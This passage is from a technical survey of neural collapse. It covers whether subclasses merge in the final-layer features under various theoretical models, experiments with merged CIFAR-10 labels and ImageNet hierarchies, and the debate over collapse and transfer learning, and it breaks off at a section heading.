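The proof of merging does not show how long merging takes. In a problem with two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^{−m}), where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The slope of the loss is −(1−p) and its curvature is p(1−p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The table compares a class in which every example has margin m with one in which half have margin m + 1 and half have m − 1.

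| Lead m | Size of the slope, 1−p | Curvature, p(1−p) | Extra average loss from the split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000025 |

Once the lead reaches 10, a gap of 2 between subgroups barely changes the loss. The gap keeps closing because the loss is steeper for the subgroup with the smaller lead, but both leads grow more slowly as they increase. Suppose that two subgroups start with leads of 4 and 6, that each feature follows the gradient of its own loss, that the weights are fixed so that w_1 − w_2 has length 1, and that there are no penalties. The gap then falls to 0.1 after about 3,300 units of time and to 0.01 after about 35,000.

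An offset at right angles to w_1 − w_2 leaves the loss unchanged, as in Xu and Liu's construction. Only regularisation removes such an offset. With W fixed, the penalty shrinks everything in these directions by the same factor, including the distance between subgroups and the scatter inside them, so the subgroups stay distinct throughout training and merge only in the limit. For example, subgroups that start 20 standard deviations apart are still 20 standard deviations apart after the distance between them has shrunk to a millionth of its original size.

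A result without any penalty might seem to contradict this. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, studied free features trained on cross-entropy alone. They proved that the smallest lead in the dataset is at most

(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C−1)√n),

and that only neural collapse reaches this bound. Once the total loss is below log 2, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) heads towards solutions that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights and features. Collapse is the best of these, and the others are saddle points.

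However, the theorem concerns directions. Without a penalty, the weights and features grow forever, and Ji and colleagues divide them by their total size. An offset of fixed length therefore tends to zero relative to everything else. Its relative size also shrinks very slowly, because the leads grow only with the logarithm of time. Ji and colleagues observed collapse in real networks without weight decay, while Zhao and colleagues did not see it in runs of practical length. The slow growth may explain part of the difference.

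### Shallow networks with real inputs

Restoring the inputs makes merging conditional. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, kept the penalty on features but required an actual ReLU network to compute them. Since ReLU features cannot be negative, the best class means are perpendicular to one another, and they become a simplex once the global mean is subtracted. In a network with one hidden layer, this requires a vector β_c for each class such that

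⟨β_c, x⟩ = 1 for every x in class c, and ⟨β_c, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in the other classes.

A network with one hidden layer can collapse the classes fully only if, for each class, some hyperplane contains all of that class's examples and has all the other classes well to one side. If the classes are not linearly separable, no such hyperplanes exist, however wide the network is. Except in special cases, they also don't exist if the inputs have fewer coordinates than a class has examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates per image and 5,000 training images per class, so a network with one hidden layer should not be able to collapse it fully. Some scatter within classes then remains even at the optimum, and differences between subgroups can be part of it.

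A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. Hong and Ling showed that if no two inputs are parallel, a sufficiently wide first layer with random weights makes collapse possible for any labels. For N training inputs, the required width is of order N log N multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. For CIFAR-10, N log N alone is more than half a million units. Their theorems describe the best solution but don't show whether training reaches it. Their loss also penalises features instead of weights, so it doesn't account for how large the weights must be to bring two very different subgroups together.

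Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, did follow the training process, with cross-entropy and no regularisation. They assume a network with one hidden layer, very small initial weights and unusually tidy data. Any two inputs with the same label must have a positive inner product, and any two with different labels a negative one. Under these and some further technical conditions, the features of each class converge to a line instead of a point. Up to overall scale, the feature of an input x in class c becomes

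s_c ⟨u_c, x⟩ φ_c,

where u_c is the direction that separates class c from the origin with the widest margin, φ_c is the direction of the class's features and s_c is a constant.

Subgroups can therefore remain distinguishable by the lengths of their features, however long training continues. If the inputs of one subgroup extend twice as far along u_c as those of another, their features stay twice as long. Everything else about the inputs disappears from the features. Min and colleagues note that rescaling every feature to length 1 would complete the collapse, so a normalisation layer before the classifier would erase this difference.

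### A wide network trained with weight decay

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, penalise the weights, as real training does. Their network has an infinitely wide first layer, a second layer of fixed width that produces the features, and a linear classifier. It trains on squared error with weight decay and a small amount of noise. Wherever the gradient is close to zero, the features approximately satisfy

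H ≈ (γ/(λN)) Wᵀ (Y − γWH) K.

Here Y contains the target scores, γ is a fixed scaling factor, λ is the weight decay on the first two layers, and K is a matrix of similarities between inputs, as measured by the first layer.

The factor Wᵀ makes every feature a combination of the classifier's weight vectors, so weight decay has removed any offset orthogonal to them. If the loss is also small, γWH is close to Y, so all examples of a class have nearly the same scores. The scores determine the feature within the span of the weight vectors, provided that W is not close to losing rank, so all examples of the class also have nearly the same feature. Wu and Mondelli prove that gradient flow reaches such points after enough time if γ is large, the regularisation is weak, and the activation function is smooth and bounded, such as tanh.

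Their experiments used classes with obvious subgroups. One relabelled MNIST digits by their remainder after division by 3, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 shared a label. Another used features from a pretrained ResNet50 as inputs and took three broad categories from CIFAR-100 (aquatic mammals, large carnivores and people), each made up of five original classes. In both cases, within-class variance fell to a small share of the total. This variance includes every direction, so the subclass means must have come close together relative to the distance between classes. It cannot show whether the remaining scatter was random or still grouped by subclass.

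The formula suggests that the variation left over within a class may well have been grouped by subgroup. Each feature is a sum of the errors Y − γWH on all training examples, weighted by how similar their inputs are to its own. Two images from the same subgroup have similar weights in K, so what is left over in their features should also be similar. The theorem implies that this leftover variation is small, but it doesn't imply that the grouping disappears.

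### Removing directions that do not affect the output

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, looked for the step inside a network that does the merging. For a predictor with derivatives J_i of its outputs with respect to input i, the average gradient outer product is

G = (1/N) Σ_i J_iᵀ J_i.

The matrix G is large in directions where a small change to the input changes the prediction, and zero in directions that do not affect it. Multiplying the data by G^{1/2} therefore shrinks variation that the predictor does not use.

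For example, a linear predictor f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ has G = wwᵀ, so G^{1/2} sends x to w⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖. This removes all variation perpendicular to w in one step. Each class becomes a point if the predictor fits targets of +1 and −1 exactly, and otherwise keeps some spread along w.

Beaglehole and colleagues built networks by repeating this step without ordinary training. At each layer they fitted a kernel predictor (a regression based on similarities between examples), multiplied the data by G^{1/2} and applied a random nonlinear map. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the data were close to a simplex after 18 layers. The multiplication accounted for all the improvement in NC1, while the random maps made NC1 worse. They also proved collapse in a limit where the number of examples and the dimension are both large and the kernels become nearly linear.

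The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct. Earlier work found that WᵀW resembles G at each layer. Beaglehole and colleagues found that, in networks trained from small initial weights, the part of each weight matrix that determines WᵀW accounts for most of the merging.

On this account, whether differences between subgroups survive depends on which features the predictor uses. If the background has no effect on the predicted label, the difference between cows on grass and cows on sand disappears. If it does, as theories of shortcut learning suggest it often will, G is large in the background direction and the difference passes to the next layer. It then disappears only to the extent that the later layers fit the labels of both groups.

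### Deep networks can beat the simplex

Part of the original result no longer holds when the unconstrained features model has more layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, placed several ReLU layers on top of free features, with squared error and a penalty on every weight matrix. They found solutions with lower loss than neural collapse for three layers and at least ten classes, or four or more layers and at least six classes.

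Depth changes what the penalty measures. When several matrices multiply to give a fixed product, the smallest possible sum of their squared sizes depends on small powers of the product's singular values. As the number of matrices grows, this approaches a count of the nonzero singular values, which is the product's rank. In deep networks, the penalty therefore favours solutions that use fewer directions. The collapsed solution in this model needs one direction for each of the C classes, but the alternative needs only about √(2C).

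With ten classes, the alternative assigns each class to a different pair of five points. In the intermediate layers, each class mean has nonzero entries only at its two points, so five dimensions are enough. Class means are closer together when their pairs share a point. A final ReLU restores the missing dimensions so that the last layer can separate all ten classes.

This makes no difference for subgroups, because Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution of this deep model still has zero within-class scatter in the last layer. If two examples of a class had different features, either one could represent the class without changing the optimal weights. The optimality condition for those weights then requires the two features to be equal. In experiments with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the class means often had low rank, but within-class scatter collapsed in every run.

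Low-rank solutions are probably uncommon in ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 runs with standard regularisation used a weight decay of 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used. In the simplified model, small weight decay and wide layers favoured the usual geometry even though its loss was higher. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy. They argue that collapse appears so often because it takes up more of the loss landscape than competing solutions.

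### Residual networks and transformers

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change the effect of depth again. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the best solutions in very deep networks with these connections approach those of the original unconstrained features model. They assume balanced classes, normalisation layers and weight decay. They also assume that identical inputs always have the same label, which isn't true of next-word prediction because the same context can be followed by different words.

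The proof relies on the fact that a deep residual network can move a feature with only a small weight penalty. Suppose a network must multiply a number by e^a using L blocks, each of which multiplies it by 1 + x. When L is large, setting x = a/L is enough, and the sum of the squared weights is L(a/L)² = a²/L, which tends to zero as depth increases. The proof assigns a separate group of blocks to each training example and moves the examples one at a time to their places on the simplex. With enough blocks, the total penalty is negligible, so the features are effectively unconstrained.

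This gives the unconstrained features model its strongest justification so far, but only for blocks with one linear layer. Blocks in standard ResNets and transformers have two. Each block then multiplies its input by 1 + x², so x must be about √(a/L), and the sum of squares no longer shrinks with depth. For these networks, the theorem requires weaker weight decay as depth increases. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which the best solution under constant weight decay never reaches collapse.

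Subgroups can survive at any finite depth, because bringing distant ones together still carries a penalty. For blocks with one linear layer, the distance from full collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, so halving it takes about four times as many blocks. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with between 2 and 34 blocks, the collapse measures improved with depth. Those runs lasted 5,000 epochs, so they are weak evidence about networks that train for a few dozen.

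## CIFAR-10 with ten classes merged into five labels

The theory predicts that subclasses eventually merge, but not how close they get in a few hundred epochs. To find out, Yang and colleagues combined known classes under shared labels and then looked for the original classes in the features. CIFAR-10's ten classes are numbered 0 to 9, and the researchers relabelled each image with the remainder when its class number is divided by five. Airplanes and dogs then shared a label, as did automobiles and frogs, birds and horses, cats and ships, and deer and trucks. The numbering is arbitrary, so most of these pairs don't look much alike.

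Training on the five labels gives a network no direct reason to tell dogs from airplanes. Consider a network that assigns probabilities to all ten original classes, and let P be the sum of its probabilities for airplane and dog. Its loss on a picture of a dog is

−log p_dog = −log P − log(p_dog / P).

The term −log P is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct pair, and −log(p_dog / P) is small when most of that pair's probability goes to the correct class. With merged labels, only −log P remains. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why finer labels can improve accuracy on a coarse task.

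Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for about 350 epochs under nine settings, combining learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with weight decays of 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. Six of the nine networks reached exactly zero training error. Two of those with the lowest learning rate ended above zero but below 0.5%, and the network with the highest learning rate and weight decay stayed well above zero. The main results come from the run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. In that run, the NC1 statistic and a measure of distance from the simplex, both computed for the five labels, fell as they do in ordinary training.

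### Distances between the original classes

The researchers then computed their table of average squared distances for the ten original classes. Classes that share a label are five places apart in the numbering, so small distances can appear along three diagonals of the 10 × 10 table. The central diagonal contains distances within a class, such as dog to dog, and the other two contain distances between classes that share a label, such as dog to airplane. Distances would be equally small on all three diagonals if the classes sharing a label merged fully, but small only on the central one if each class collapsed separately.

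The trained network fell between these cases. The central line appeared early in training, when the features formed ten clusters, and the other two appeared later as partners moved towards each other. At the end, with zero training error, distances within a class were still visibly smaller than distances between partners. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired the classes at random. They published the distances as heatmaps without listing the values, so readers can see that the partners had not fully merged but cannot tell how large the remaining gap was.

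### Recovering the ten classes

To test how much information the gap carried, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ten original labels from the features:

1. They took the training features of each merged label and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places points near each other if they are close neighbours in the original space.
2. They split each label's points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of two movable centres. This gave ten clusters in total.
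3. They treated the clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier on the original, unreduced features to predict them.
4. They measured this classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, using the ten true labels.

The classifier reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a linear probe trained on the true labels or a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start. The clusters have no names, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to classes and reported the best result. This could hardly have inflated the score, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to match them within the merged labels, and swapping a single pair would misclassify nearly a fifth of the test images.

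Test features collapse less than training features, so a linear probe with true labels could succeed on test images even if the training features had merged. But the clustering step found the hidden classes in the training features, so these had not merged. The step required knowing that each label contained two classes. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024), which studies how to recover fine classes from coarse labels, also assumes that the number of fine classes is known or can be estimated.

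*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) is the main example of earlier work that used similar clusters to find subclasses for robust training. It concerned subclasses on which a model's accuracy differed widely, but Yang and colleagues found separate clusters even without such a difference.

They also extended one run to 1,000 epochs. The distance table still showed a difference between partners and members of the same original class, and a t-SNE plot of airplanes and dogs still showed separate clusters, so the substructure survives much longer training than most people would use. However, t-SNE largely discards the scale of a gap, so it would show two clusters even if they had moved much closer together. The experiment also does not show whether the gap is permanent or closes very slowly, which the theory would allow.

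### Why similar subclasses stay mixed

Dogs and airplanes look so different that a network may need separate features to recognise them. Suppose one feature is 1 for airplanes and 0 for dogs, and another is the reverse. A last layer that adds the two features gives both kinds of image a score of 1. The subclasses sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the weight vector, (1, 1). Such an offset doesn't change the score, so only regularisation favours merging the subclasses.

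One set of features may work for subclasses that look alike. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which officially groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five similar classes each. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the superclasses, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together in the features but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the three other invertebrates in their superclass were easier to distinguish. When they instead merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups of five, the subclasses separated much more clearly.

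These comparisons rest on t-SNE plots of a few superclasses, but in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the same effect with a numerical score. They used subsets of ImageNet whose superclasses group visually related classes. For one subset, with 13 superclasses of four classes each, they also made a version that assigned the classes to superclasses at random. They trained networks on the superclass labels and clustered the features of validation images within each superclass. They then measured how well the clusters matched the hidden classes using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match.

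With natural superclasses, the score was low but above zero throughout the network. Shuffling raised it considerably in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, particularly near the output. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network may learn separate features for each subclass when the subclasses share few visual traits, as in the airplane and dog example.

A cluster that appears within a natural class in a single network may not correspond to any stable subgroup in the data. Training runs that differed only in their random seed had similar scores but often grouped the images differently. Agreement between runs was much higher in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled superclasses, where the clusters also matched the true subclasses best.

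A cow on grass and a cow on sand share a label and most of their visible traits, so the pair is more like a bicycle and a motorcycle than an airplane and a dog. The strong recovery on merged CIFAR-10 is therefore close to a best case. But a background takes up much of an image and often helps to predict the label, so a network may be more likely to represent it than the difference between two kinds of cycle.

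### Dependence on architecture and training

Yang and colleagues also found hidden classes in the features of a DenseNet-121, but not in those of a VGG network. For VGG, the three lines in the distance table appeared at almost the same time and were about equally dark throughout training. The researchers could not explain the difference. ResNet and DenseNet have connections that skip over layers and VGG does not, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of these connections.

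Nguyen and Kornblith's results suggest that the choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Their VGG-16 did separate the hidden classes, with the best clusters in the first of its three fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, the clusters generally improved to the end of the network. Yang and colleagues examined only the last-layer features, where a VGG network may already have lost some of the separation. This is at most a partial explanation, because the two studies used different VGG versions, data and measures.

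Nguyen and Kornblith also tested VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using the statistics of the current batch. The best clusters moved to an earlier layer but did not improve. A vision transformer also has skip connections, but its peak score was lower than ResNet-50's on both the natural and the shuffled superclasses, so skip connections alone do not guarantee good clusters.

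Training a ResNet-50 with squared error instead of cross-entropy gave similar scores through most of the network but lower scores in the last few layers. We would expect a loss that pulls each class more tightly together to have the greatest effect there.

Learning rate and weight decay changed the strength of the substructure in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but Yang and colleagues left the details for future work. Nguyen and Kornblith's results on the shuffled ImageNet subset count against the idea that longer training steadily erases subclasses everywhere. Most layers' scores changed little after the first quarter of training, while those of the fully connected layers kept rising. The scores come from validation images, however, so they do not show that training features were moving apart.

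### Four Gaussian clusters with two labels

Yang and colleagues also proved that a small network can keep subclasses apart. Their data form four clusters of equal size in d dimensions. Each input is a cluster mean plus Gaussian noise, and the four means are perpendicular to each other and have the same length. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 the label −1.

The network has one hidden layer. Its output is the sum of its neurons' activations, because the last layer's weights are fixed at 1. Each neuron computes z = ⟨w, x⟩ from its weight vector w and the input x, then applies an activation that equals z³/3 for small z. Training starts from small random weights and minimises −yf/2, where y is the label and f is the output. This loss approximates the usual logistic loss while f is small.

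The theorem states that after a certain number of steps, with high probability, two inputs from cluster 1 have much more similar features than an input from cluster 1 and an input from cluster 2, even though both clusters have the same label.

The separation comes from the random starting weights. Let a be the inner product of a neuron's weights with the mean of cluster 1, and let τ be the length of that mean. The slope of the activation is z², so the n/4 examples of the cluster together change a at a rate of about τ²a²/8. The solution is

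a(t) = 1 / (1/a(0) − τ²t/8).

With time measured in units that make τ²/8 equal to 1, a neuron that starts at a = 0.1 reaches 0.5 at time 8, while one that starts at −0.1 shrinks to −0.056. After cubing, their activations are about 0.042 and −0.00006, so the first neuron responds to the cluster and the second hardly does.

The same applies to cluster 2. Because the means are perpendicular, a neuron's starting alignment with one cluster is independent of its alignment with the other. About a quarter of the neurons start positively aligned with cluster 1 and negatively aligned with cluster 2, and another quarter start the other way round. The two clusters therefore activate different sets of neurons. Inputs from the same cluster get similar features because every example in the cluster strengthens the response to the shared mean, while the response to the noise in any single example grows much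 less.

The theorem assumes that the input dimension d is much larger than the cube of the number of examples. The explicit version of the proof also requires each cluster mean to be at least 64 times as long as a typical noise vector. In the example parameters that Yang and colleagues give, that ratio is d^0.02, which reaches 64 only when d is about 10⁹⁰, so the theorem is best read as a statement about a limit.

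The proof also covers only the early part of training, while the neurons' inputs are still below 1 in size, and it includes neither weight decay nor a trained last layer. It explains how subclasses can become separate without their own labels, but it does not show that they stay separate in the terminal phase.

Experiments on similar data partly fill the gap between the theorem and practice. Yang and colleagues generated eight clusters of 500 points, merged them in pairs into four labels, and trained a two-layer network for 1,000 steps. They divided the average squared distance between partner subclasses by the average squared distance within a subclass. For subclasses of equal size, this ratio is

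1 + 2 tr Σ_sub / tr Σ_in,

so a value of 1 means no substructure. The ratio rose as the clusters moved further apart, and also with the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer. When the researchers gave some labels two similar clusters, the ratio for those labels depended on how far apart the two were, in line with the CIFAR-100 results. Weight decay made no difference, but 1,000 steps may be too few for it to remove much.

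*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a related arrangement at a much larger scale. The model learns to match 214 million images of organisms with text giving each organism's taxonomic classification. The text does not include sex or life stage, but the features still separate them within a species, mostly along directions perpendicular to the differences between species. This separation grew with the amount of training data. Gu and colleagues also proved that once species are well separated, the training objective mainly penalizes variation along the differences between species and only slightly penalizes perpendicular variation. Training on image and text pairs differs from ordinary classification, so this is not direct evidence about neural collapse, but it does show that a model can learn to distinguish many classes without losing the variation within them.

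### Labels split at random

Yang and colleagues also randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, which gave 20 finer labels. Nothing visible distinguishes one half of the dogs from the other, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising individual images.

Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class. The two halves of each class later moved apart, but at the end they were still closer to each other than to the other classes. In a simplex, all 20 class means would be the same distance apart. The content of the images therefore affected the distances between labels as well as the arrangement inside each label.

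### Categories above the 1,000 ImageNet classes

ImageNet allows a similar test with natural categories, because its classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy of meanings. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained networks on the 1,000 ordinary classes and then evaluated them with broader labels. They divided the classes into three groups, artifacts (522), animals (398) and others (80), and formed three random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

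The networks learned the broad categories much sooner than the random groups. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs on the three categories and after 64 epochs on the random groups. By the end of training, its accuracy was 79% on the individual classes, 97.7% on the categories and 87.6% on the random groups. If its mistakes had been spread at random over the other classes, we would expect about 88% on either grouping. Most of its mistakes, such as confusing one animal with another, therefore stayed inside the correct category.

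The advantage also appeared at finer levels. For animal images divided into 18 groups, training took 48 epochs to reach 95% of the best accuracy with the WordNet groups and 114 with random ones. Malashin and colleagues found a weaker effect on CIFAR-100 and a similar one in a language model trained to classify encyclopedia entries. They attribute the effect to features shared by classes in a category, because the neurons that detect those features receive more training.

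To measure collapse, they trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs with the 2020 recipe. They computed each category's mean by averaging the means of its classes, and averaged the weight vectors in the same way. Some properties of collapse appeared earlier for the three categories than for the 1,000 classes, but the category means did not approach a simplex.

On its own, the missing simplex is not evidence that the hierarchy survived. If all 1,000 class means formed a perfect simplex, the squared distance between the averages of two groups of k₁ and k₂ classes would be proportional to

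1/k₁ + 1/k₂.

If the classes collapsed perfectly, averages over larger groups of classes would lie closer together. The animal and artifact means would be only about 55% as far apart as either is from the mean of the 80 other classes, so the three categories could not form a simplex. Random groups of the same sizes would show the same pattern.

The positions of the class means are better evidence. Malashin and colleagues plotted them with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and found that related classes still lay near each other in the last epoch, although the pattern had faded. Plots of individual images showed no such hierarchy. The researchers think averaging removed noise that hid it. Relations between classes could therefore seem to have disappeared from an image-level plot when they had only become weak compared with the remaining scatter.

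This network had only partly collapsed. Malashin and colleagues expect that a larger network trained for longer would collapse fully on ImageNet, but they did not test this. They also trained a version with randomly flipped images, which did not reach 100% training accuracy and showed no collapse in the UMAP plots. This supports the suspicion that augmentation hinders collapse, though they tested only one network and one kind of augmentation.

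### Whether the structure fades

In a separate ResNet-50 run, Malashin and colleagues measured the correlation between distances in feature space and distances in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then began to fall. Similar classes seem to start close together and then slowly spread out, but 200 epochs were too few to show where this ends.

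Smaller networks can train for much longer. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers for 10,000 epochs on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each label combined one of two colours with one of four shapes. "Red circle" and "red square" were separate labels, and nothing in the loss indicated that they shared a colour.

After 30 epochs, labels that shared a colour or a shape had more similar features than labels that shared neither. By the end of training, this pattern had weakened and the features were close to a simplex. The largest networks had the clearest early structure and also came closest to a simplex, so the early structure was not simply due to too little capacity. In a harder language with nested phrases, traces of the shared categories remained after 10,000 epochs, especially in narrow networks.

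Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis argue that the semantic structure seen in image classifiers may be a temporary phase too. This fits the fading hierarchy on ImageNet and could also apply to the randomly split CIFAR-10 labels. Their results are weaker evidence about subclasses that share a label. Their languages contained such subclasses, since a red circle could be dark, medium or light red, but their main comparison tracked similarities between labels and did not test whether the shades merged. Their simplest dataset also had only 800 examples, so the 10,000 epochs of training on it are a poor guide to how long airplanes and dogs would take to merge in a network trained on 50,000 photographs.

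## Unseen data and finer labels

Collapse is usually measured on a network's training images. A network could send every training image of a class to one point and still scatter new images widely, which matters because reusing its features for another task means applying them to new images. Researchers have disagreed about whether collapse extends to new images and whether it makes the features more or less useful.

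### Collapse on test images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation and has no clear connection to performance on new data. They distinguish three versions of NC1. All of them describe what happens as training continues forever on a training set of fixed size:

- Train collapse: every training example of a class reaches that class's point.
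- Weak test collapse: every new example reaches one of the C class points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: every new example reaches the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because the definition covers training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to place all later images correctly. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since one could add layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted class. Ordinary networks lack these layers and would have to map a continuous range of images onto a few points.

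Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five small image datasets, continuing well past zero training error. They measured the ratio tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B on both training and test images. For weak collapse, they used distances to the nearest of C cluster centres instead of the correct class mean. The test ratio stayed far above zero in every setting. The training ratio was much lower, although it did not always become negligible on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

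They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. Larger training sets gave tighter classes on test images but looser ones on training images. Each run stopped when the training loss reached one millionth, so the looser training classes may only mean that larger datasets take longer to collapse.

The degree of collapse on the training data also varies widely between tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that, in the 2020 experiments, within-class variation was about 0.0001 times between-class variation on MNIST but exceeded it on the reduced ImageNet.

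### Transfer to finer labels

If a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, and its features collapse on test images, even weakly, then every test image maps to one of two points. A classifier that uses these features can give only one answer per point, so it can predict at most two of the ten classes and get at most 20% of images right. In general, with C training labels and K equally common finer classes, accuracy on the finer classes is at most C/K.

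Hui and colleagues use this argument to show that full test collapse would make features nearly useless for finer tasks. Real features can support much higher accuracy than full collapse would allow. In the merged-label CIFAR-10 experiment of Yang and colleagues, full collapse to five labels would have limited accuracy on the original ten classes to 50%, but a linear classifier on the learned features reached over 93%.

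To test the effect of partial collapse, Hui and colleagues trained two networks, each on two broad labels, and saved copies at different stages of training. One network learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using 1,000 images. The other learned to separate animals from objects in 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which excluded dogs and deer to balance the labels. They then retrained each copy on the original classes, using 500 new images for the ten digits and 10,000 for the eight remaining CIFAR-10 classes. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result for each copy. Copies with stronger collapse on the training data were less accurate on the finer task.

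This shows that training for too long on broad labels can produce a worse starting point, but it doesn't isolate collapse as the cause. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so their earlier layers may have changed in other harmful ways. Retraining also adjusted every layer, so the final accuracy is only indirect evidence about the information left in the collapsed features. The researchers did not report results for frozen features, which they said transferred much worse.

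### Transfer to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They wanted to explain why a network trained on many classes can often learn new ones from a few examples each. Their measure for a pair of classes is the class-distance normalised variance,

V = (v_1 + v_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²),

where v_1 and v_2 are the average squared distances from examples to their own class mean. If the means form a simplex and all classes have equal variance, V is (C−1)/(2C) times the plain ratio, or about half of it when there are many classes.

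Their first theorem shows that V on new images of the training classes is at most its value on the training images plus an error that typically shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound of the same order for the gap in within-class variance between training data and the whole population.

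The second theorem covers new classes, assuming that classes are drawn at random from a common pool, much as ordinary learning theory assumes for images. If V is small on average for the training classes, it should also be small for new ones, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes. This requires the means of all classes in the pool to be at least some minimum distance apart.

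A small V then limits the error of a nearest-mean classifier. With k new classes and n examples of each, the error is at most

16(k−1) V (1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five examples each, the bound is 76.8V, which is uninformative unless V is below about 0.013. The bound supports the general argument but does not predict the accuracy of the networks in the experiments.

In those experiments, Galanti and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted a linear classifier to a few examples from each of five new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, their best variant reached 61.3% accuracy with one example per class and 74.7% with five. Random guessing would give 20%, and the best other methods in their comparison reached 65.7% and 82.1%. During training, V fell on test images of the training classes. It remained relatively large on new classes, except in a dataset of handwritten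 characters.

### What the two sides agree on

Hui and colleagues object that this is not test collapse, because their definition holds the size of the training set fixed. The bounds of Galanti and colleagues reach zero only if the numbers of images and classes also grow. The results are compatible once the definitions are matched. New images cluster more tightly as the training set grows, but if its size is fixed, some scatter remains among them however long the network trains.

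The strongest collapse on the training data did not go with the best transfer in either paper, although the two seem to disagree on this point. When Galanti and colleagues increased the number of training classes from 5 to 60, V rose on the training images but fell on new classes, and accuracy on the new classes improved.

The remaining difference is the new task. To recognise wolves after training on other animals, a network needs the new class to form its own cluster. Telling dog breeds apart after training on the label "dog" depends on differences that the training did not directly reward the network for keeping. The second theorem does not cover fully merged breeds, because their means are the same.

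If the subclasses have not fully merged, the difficulty of separating them depends on V between them. For a class with two equal subclasses, V is tr Σ_in / (4 tr Σ_sub), with both traces taken within that class. V can stay the same while the classes tighten, as in the earlier example with four clusters, so stronger collapse does not always make the finer task harder for a linear classifier.

### Supervised contrastive learning

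Some training methods aim for tight classes more directly. Supervised contrastive learning compares the features of different examples, and a classifier can be fitted afterwards. Every feature has length 1. For example i, let P(i) be the other examples in the batch with the same label. The loss is

loss_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log( exp(⟨h_i, h_p⟩/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(⟨h_i, h_a⟩/τ) ),

where a runs over all other examples in the batch. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

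The numerator pulls examples of the same class together. The denominator pushes all examples apart, including those of the same class, but within a class the pull is stronger. The slope of the loss with respect to the similarity ⟨h_i, h_p⟩ is

(1/τ)(q_p − 1/|P(i)|),

where q_p is the share of the denominator that comes from p. Other classes contribute part of the denominator, so the shares of same-class examples add up to less than 1 and their average slope is negative. Increasing all the similarities within a class by the same amount therefore lowers the loss.

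At the optimum of the loss, each class becomes a single point and the points form a simplex. *The Details Matter* (2022) credits this result to Graf and colleagues, and researchers call it class collapse. As in the unconstrained features model, subclasses merge because the loss does not distinguish them.

### Losses that spread out a class

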